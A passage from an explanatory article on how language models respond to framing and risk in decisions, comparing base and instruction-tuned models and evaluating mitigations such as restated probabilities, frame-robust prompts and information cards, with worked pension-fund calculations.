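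Their method also differs from Payne's in an important way. The models predicted what a person would do, whereas in Payne's method they made a single choice themselves, as a coach. Each transcript also included the participant's earlier responses, so a model could base its prediction on that person's habits, such as having avoided every gamble in the first thirty-nine choices.

Huang and colleagues reached a different result with three pairs of Qwen3 models. At a temperature of 0, 2 of 42 response patterns from the base models were human-like, compared with 5 of 42 after instruction tuning. The base models gave the mathematically derived figure in 17 cases, compared with 8 for the tuned models. Instruction tuning lowered the bids in 25 of 48 comparisons, but 30 of the 42 patterns stayed in the same category.

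That is weak evidence against the association explanation. The two groups showed only 2 and 5 human-like patterns, so both are close to zero. One of the three "base" models may not have been a base model. The name of its source lacks the "Base" label that the other two have, and Qwen normally uses the unlabelled name for the post-trained version. Base models' training text also includes textbooks and worked solutions, so a base model that answers $21 may also be imitating human writing, in this case the writing of mathematicians.

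In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The prompts were neutral, cautious or bold in tone.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
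| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

Changing the tone moved the Llama base model by about 10 points and its instruction-tuned version by 27, compared with 20 and 29 for Qwen. The instruction-tuned models' choices between lotteries were also more regular. A fitted formula predicted 70% of the base Llama's choices and 94% of the tuned version's, compared with 75% and 83% for Qwen. Such percentages can mislead, because a model that nearly always took the safer lottery would be easy to predict even if it chose without weighing the options. But together with the survey, these results suggest that instruction tuning makes a model respond more strongly to the answer a prompt seems to call for.

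That complicates the simple picture that models learn people's habits from text and later training gradually removes them. Payne's prompts assign the model a role, and a model trained to follow instructions may play it more thoroughly than a base model would. Post-training could therefore weaken human-like quirks in general while strengthening the response to an assigned role, and the story effects in GPT-4o or Claude 4 could come partly from pretraining and partly from post-training.

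None of the three comparisons settles this, because none varied the cover story while keeping the payoffs fixed. A direct test would give the same stories to a base model and its post-trained version. Base models continue a text rather than answer a question, so the experimenter would have to write each story up to the moment of decision and compare the probabilities of the possible next words. If the base model already favoured BLITZ for the losing team, post-training couldn't be the source of that preference.

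### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A model's choices alone can't show where in the model a preference comes from. Huang and colleagues list training data, instruction tuning, safety policies and the prominence of the mathematics as possible sources of their results, and say that their experiments can't distinguish between them. Altering a model's internal parameters and observing what changes gives more direct causal evidence.

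Wang and colleagues did this by training six small models to choose between lotteries as an imaginary person with a known attitude to risk would. For some of these imaginary people, they used a standard family of value functions:

u(x) = x^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), or ln x when θ = 1

The parameter θ sets the attitude to risk. For an even chance of $100 or $200, which has an expected value of $150, the certainty equivalent is about $141 when θ is 1, $144 when θ is 0.71 and $179 when θ is −5, which is strongly risk-seeking. Showing the models up to 40 examples of the target's choices in the prompt didn't help them imitate the target, but training did. After training with a method that raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to the other one, the models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices on new lotteries, depending on the model and the target.

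Wang and colleagues then gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about risks in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained to be strongly risk-seeking became much more willing to take financial risks, but its answers in the other four areas changed relatively little.

Training on gambles over money mostly changed how the model treated financial risk, whereas a single general attitude to risk should have shifted in all five areas. This fits a model that has learned separate associations for each subject, which could be how merger stories, sports reports and histories of diplomacy leave it with different habits in each. The result doesn't prove that ordinary training text has this effect. Also, the model rates how likely it is to do the risky things on the questionnaire without being told the payoffs, so a new way of valuing dollars has no clear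 implication for, say, a dangerous sport.

Broader training data can produce habits that generalize to more situations. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model given extra training on people's responses in many different psychological experiments. On experiments outside its training set, it predicted people's responses better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. That improvement is larger than the typical loss from instruction tuning, but it is again an improvement in predicting people, and doesn't show what Centaur would choose if it were the coach.

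## When is it a fault to respond to the story, and can the response be reduced?

Human writing contains good judgment as well as bias, so tracing an effect to it doesn't show that the effect is a mistake. The usual standard is invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, count two descriptions as equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, see them as the same problem.

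Their example is a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. When people read these figures as numbers of survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they read them as numbers of deaths. The wording influenced experienced physicians at least as much as patients. Since 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, this looks like a clear violation, although Sher and McKenzie would call it one only if the speaker's choice of wording carries no relevant information.

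In Payne's final, by contrast, a coach who read both versions would see that being level and being 15 points behind are different problems. Invariance doesn't require the same choice when a story changes what the outcomes are worth.

### Two ways to guarantee invariance

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) proposes only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to translate every version of a problem into the same standard form before choosing, for example by always counting survivors rather than deaths. The other is to choose by expected value, as several leading models of 2026 nearly always do.

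Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in expected value for decisions about lives, but called it "clearly inadequate for financial choices". A family that can't afford to lose its house is right to insure it, even though the premium exceeds the average loss. Kahneman and Tversky also thought expected value was useless for outcomes with no objective measure. The biodiversity index in one of Mikaelson and colleagues' stories comes close to being such an outcome.

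Even choosing by expected value guarantees the same choice across framings only if everyone averages the same quantity. Suppose the safe fund in the pension story guarantees 7.5% a year for ten years.

| Description | Safe fund | Risky fund | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 7.5% | 12% or 2%, average 7% | Safe |
| Value of $1 after ten years | $2.06 | $3.11 or $1.22, average $2.16 | Risky |

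Both rows describe the same two funds. A model that averages whatever number the prompt contains would pick the safe fund in the first row and the risky one in the second. Switching between them is a framing effect in the strict sense, even though the model's arithmetic is correct. Mikaelson and colleagues stated only annual returns, so we can't tell from their results how often models would switch.

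### The pension fund

In one run, Claude Opus 5 chose the safe fund even though it guaranteed only 6%. It calculated that the risky fund would end up larger on average, but argued that a pension fund owes its members fixed amounts, so the aim should be to maximise the chance of paying them. A surplus mostly lowers later contributions, while a shortfall leads to smaller pensions or higher contributions from teachers and taxpayers. In other runs it added that the fund would get only one ten-year outcome, so good and bad results couldn't average out.

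Fixed promises change what an extra dollar is worth, so these are not responses to irrelevant wording. Several models that otherwise respond only to the numbers also seem to account for this, since the story about fixed promises was the only one that made them more cautious.

However, the right choice depends on how much the fund has promised, which the story leaves out. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 5% in one run and chose the gamble in another. Its stated reason for gambling was that 5% is below the 6.5% to 7% that pension funds typically assume, and it called the safe choice "a false form of prudence".

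The two runs also disagreed about how risk-averse a manager must be to prefer the guarantee. Both used the family of value functions in which θ sets the attitude to risk. If a manager cares about the value of each dollar after ten years, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed annual return of:

r = [½ × 3.11^(1−θ) + ½ × 1.22^(1−θ)]^(1 / (10 × (1−θ))) − 1

| θ | Equivalent guaranteed return |
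|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 8.0% |
| 1 (using logarithms) | 6.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.8% |

In the run where Opus 5 accepted 5%, it correctly said that the guarantee is better when θ is about 5. In the run where it gambled, it said that the risky fund is still worth about 5.9% a year when θ is 10. That figure would be right if the 12% or 2% return lasted a single year, but here the same return lasts for the whole decade. On ten-year wealth, a guaranteed 5% is better for any θ above about 2.8. Opus 5 identified relevant features of the story both times, but it gave opposite advice on the same question, and one answer relied on a faulty calculation.

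### Predictability or fit

The main advantage of following the numbers is that users know what they will get. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the more a model's choices depend on context, the less a test in one setting predicts its behaviour in another. They imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model on a small sum before letting it manage the whole portfolio. If the model becomes more cautious with the larger sum, the manager loses expected profit in a way the test could not have revealed. Expected value is also easy to check, and a user who wants more caution can ask for it.

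It is a particularly good policy for many small, independent decisions, because the results tend to average out. A pension fund that makes one ten-year bet doesn't have that protection, and its members don't benefit if the same model advises a thousand other funds and most of them do well.

A model may be right to respond to context, because it usually chooses for someone else, and that person may not be risk-neutral. In the token game, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a person. Opus 5's dropped from 9.10 to 7.98, and GPT-5.6's did not change. The first two models moved in a sensible direction, but the prompt didn't describe the person, so the adjustment relied on a guess about people in general. Someone who wants the highest average payoff would be better off with GPT-5.6.

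Neither policy is best for every decision. The case for plain arithmetic is strong when decisions are small and repeated. For a decision like the pension fund's, a good adviser would ask what return the fund needs, or at least give the rate at which the advice would change.

### Restating the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of making advice less sensitive to gain-loss wording. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 32 rewritten decisions from their follow-up, and collected 1,152 pairs of answers for each method.

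The first method replaces the user's statement about the odds with a standard one that covers both outcomes. A "60% chance that it will" succeed and a "40% chance that it will not" both become "The probability that it will lead to a positive outcome is 60%", followed by the 40% probability that it won't. The second method, a frame-robust prompt, keeps the user's sentence and tells the model to work out both probabilities, base its advice on them and on the facts rather than on positive or negative phrasing, and mention any missing information that it needs.

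| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Extra risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, untreated | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| With the frame-robust instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.154 |
| With restated probabilities | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

Restating the probabilities puts the same sentence in both versions, so the model receives the same prompt twice and only random variation can make its answers differ. This seems to remove the effect completely, since answers to an unchanged conversational prompt also differed 7.1% of the time. The method would work equally well on any model, however biased.

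Restating problems in a standard form is Kahneman and Tversky's first route to invariance, and they warned that this is easier to advise than to do. In a public health decision, for example, someone has to decide whether the standard form counts deaths from one disease, from all diseases or from every cause. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by using events that either happen or don't, but they still had to choose which outcome to state first, and their standard sentence always starts with success. The published results show how often the answers agreed but not what the models recommended, so the restated version may have produced advice closer to the advice for gain wording, closer to the advice for loss wording or somewhere in between.

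The instruction was a harder test of the models because the original wording stayed in the prompt. If random variation remained at about 7%, the instruction removed roughly 40% of the wording effect. Understanding that two descriptions are equivalent doesn't always help people either. When Kahneman and Tversky showed respondents their conflicting answers to the disease problem, many were puzzled but still wanted to save lives for certain in one version and gamble in the other.

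Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in 18 of the 1,152 pairs with the instruction, compared with 6 without it. Zhang and colleagues don't consider this a reliable increase, but it is a reason to check whether such instructions have side effects.

### Letting the model read more

Chandramouli and Gernand added information instead of changing the wording. They gave the model a problem and the names of seven cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. The model selected cards, up to a limit of two, three or four, and received a line about each option from each selected card. It then chose an option. The table shows the resulting gap in safe choices between gain and loss wording, in percentage points.

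| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But as the limit rose from two cards to four, the gap grew again for Qwen3 and nearly doubled for GPT-4o-mini. The format may also explain part of the initial drop, because models answered in one turn without cards and in two turns with them.

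The cards' slant against the gamble is a more serious problem. In the outbreak, the safe programme takes effect immediately, while the gamble takes about two weeks and could have unknown side effects. In the fund problem, a failed gamble might breach loan conditions. Only the benefits card favours the gamble. When limited to three or four cards, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

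Reasons against the gamble can shrink the gap without making a model any less sensitive to wording. Suppose that loss wording always multiplies the odds of a safe choice by 0.12:

| | Safe with gain wording | Odds | Odds with loss wording | Safe with loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cards | 90% | 9 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 38 points |
| With cards against the gamble | 99% | 99 to 1 | 11.9 to 1 | 92% | 7 points |

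The gap shrinks because almost everyone now chooses the safe option, whatever the wording. Something similar may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording multiplied its odds of choosing the safe option by about 0.12 both without cards and with up to four. The estimate with cards has a wide 95% interval, from 0.03 to 0.5. In four of the other five models, the estimated effect on the odds weakened with cards. Such estimates are unreliable when nearly every answer to gain wording is safe, but these four suggest that the cards may have done more than discourage gambling.

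Discouragement can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gambled more with loss wording as it read more. Its safe choices with that wording fell from 60% with two cards to 34% with four. The benefits card is one possible cause, because the model opened it in 41% of runs with the lower limit and 86% with the higher one. But GPT-4.1 also opened that card more often, going from 12% to 82%, and its gap shrank.

The cards also show a model both wordings, since the benefits cards describe what each option keeps and the worst-case cards describe what it loses. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest testing cards that are balanced between the options. Another group of models could read cards that only restate the outcomes, which would show how much of the reduction comes from seeing both wordings.

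### Stating the goal

The third approach is to tell the model what to maximise. In the rewording tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, adding a sentence that did this caused most of the change in choices in the crop story, but choices barely changed in stories with a stated threshold, such as the closure of a bridge. Before the rewording, the models were about equally far from expected value with and without a threshold, so their starting points don't explain the difference.

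They tentatively suggest that a model answers consistently when the prompt implies a single rule. A stated threshold suggests "never cross this line", and a stated goal suggests "get as much as possible". With neither, the model has no fixed rule for whether to maximise the quantity or show restraint, so a small change in the prompt can change its answer.

However, adding a goal changes the decision problem as well as its description. An adviser whose only job is to maximise the average harvest has less reason to worry about a failed crop than one who looks after a region in drought. If the adviser switches to the risky crop when given that goal, the earlier caution wasn't necessarily a bias. Adding the same goal to the pension story would mean telling the manager to disregard the promises that made caution reasonable.

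Sticking consistently to a threshold isn't always good either. A rule against ever closing the bridge would be a poor one if closing it for a day did little harm and the gamble offered a large benefit.

### Removing the wording but keeping the context

A method can make answers agree either by weakening the influence of irrelevant wording or by making the model less sensitive to things that matter. For example, a model that answered "uncertain" to every question in the advice study would never change its recommendation, but it would be useless. Zhang and colleagues warn that advice can be consistent and still inappropriate.

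Telling the two apart takes two measurements on the treated model. The first is how often its choice changes between equivalent wordings, which should be no more often than between repeats of the same prompt. The second is how much its choice responds when a relevant fact changes, which should be as much as was appropriate before treatment. None of the three studies reports both.

Restating probabilities is the safest of the methods because it alters only one sentence and leaves the model with all the other information about the user's situation. It may, however, remove any doubt that the user's wording hinted at. Zhang and colleagues also have some of the data for the second measurement, since the treated prompts used chances of success from 20% to 80%. If the advice still became more favourable as the odds improved, the models hadn't simply stopped using the information in the prompt. The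 published results for the treated prompts average over all four probabilities, so they don't show whether this happened.

The card experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the relevant facts, because the cards change both together. The comparison of stories with and without thresholds comes closer. It shows that a stated consequence can keep its influence through many changes of wording, but not that models respond to it sensibly. Testing that would require changing the consequence itself. In the pension story, an experimenter could state that the fund needs 5% a year in one version and 7% in another, with a guaranteed 6% in both. A manager who wants the best chance of paying the pensions should take the guarantee in the first version and the gamble in the second, however the returns are worded.

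Mikaelson and colleagues built part of such a test into their token game. Some of the sentences they added are plainly irrelevant, such as "It is a Tuesday." Others could reasonably matter, such as a promise to donate to charity in proportion to the tokens. Their stability figures combine both kinds. Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.9 tokens across these sentences, which would be a defect if the day of the week caused it but might be good judgment if the charity donation did.
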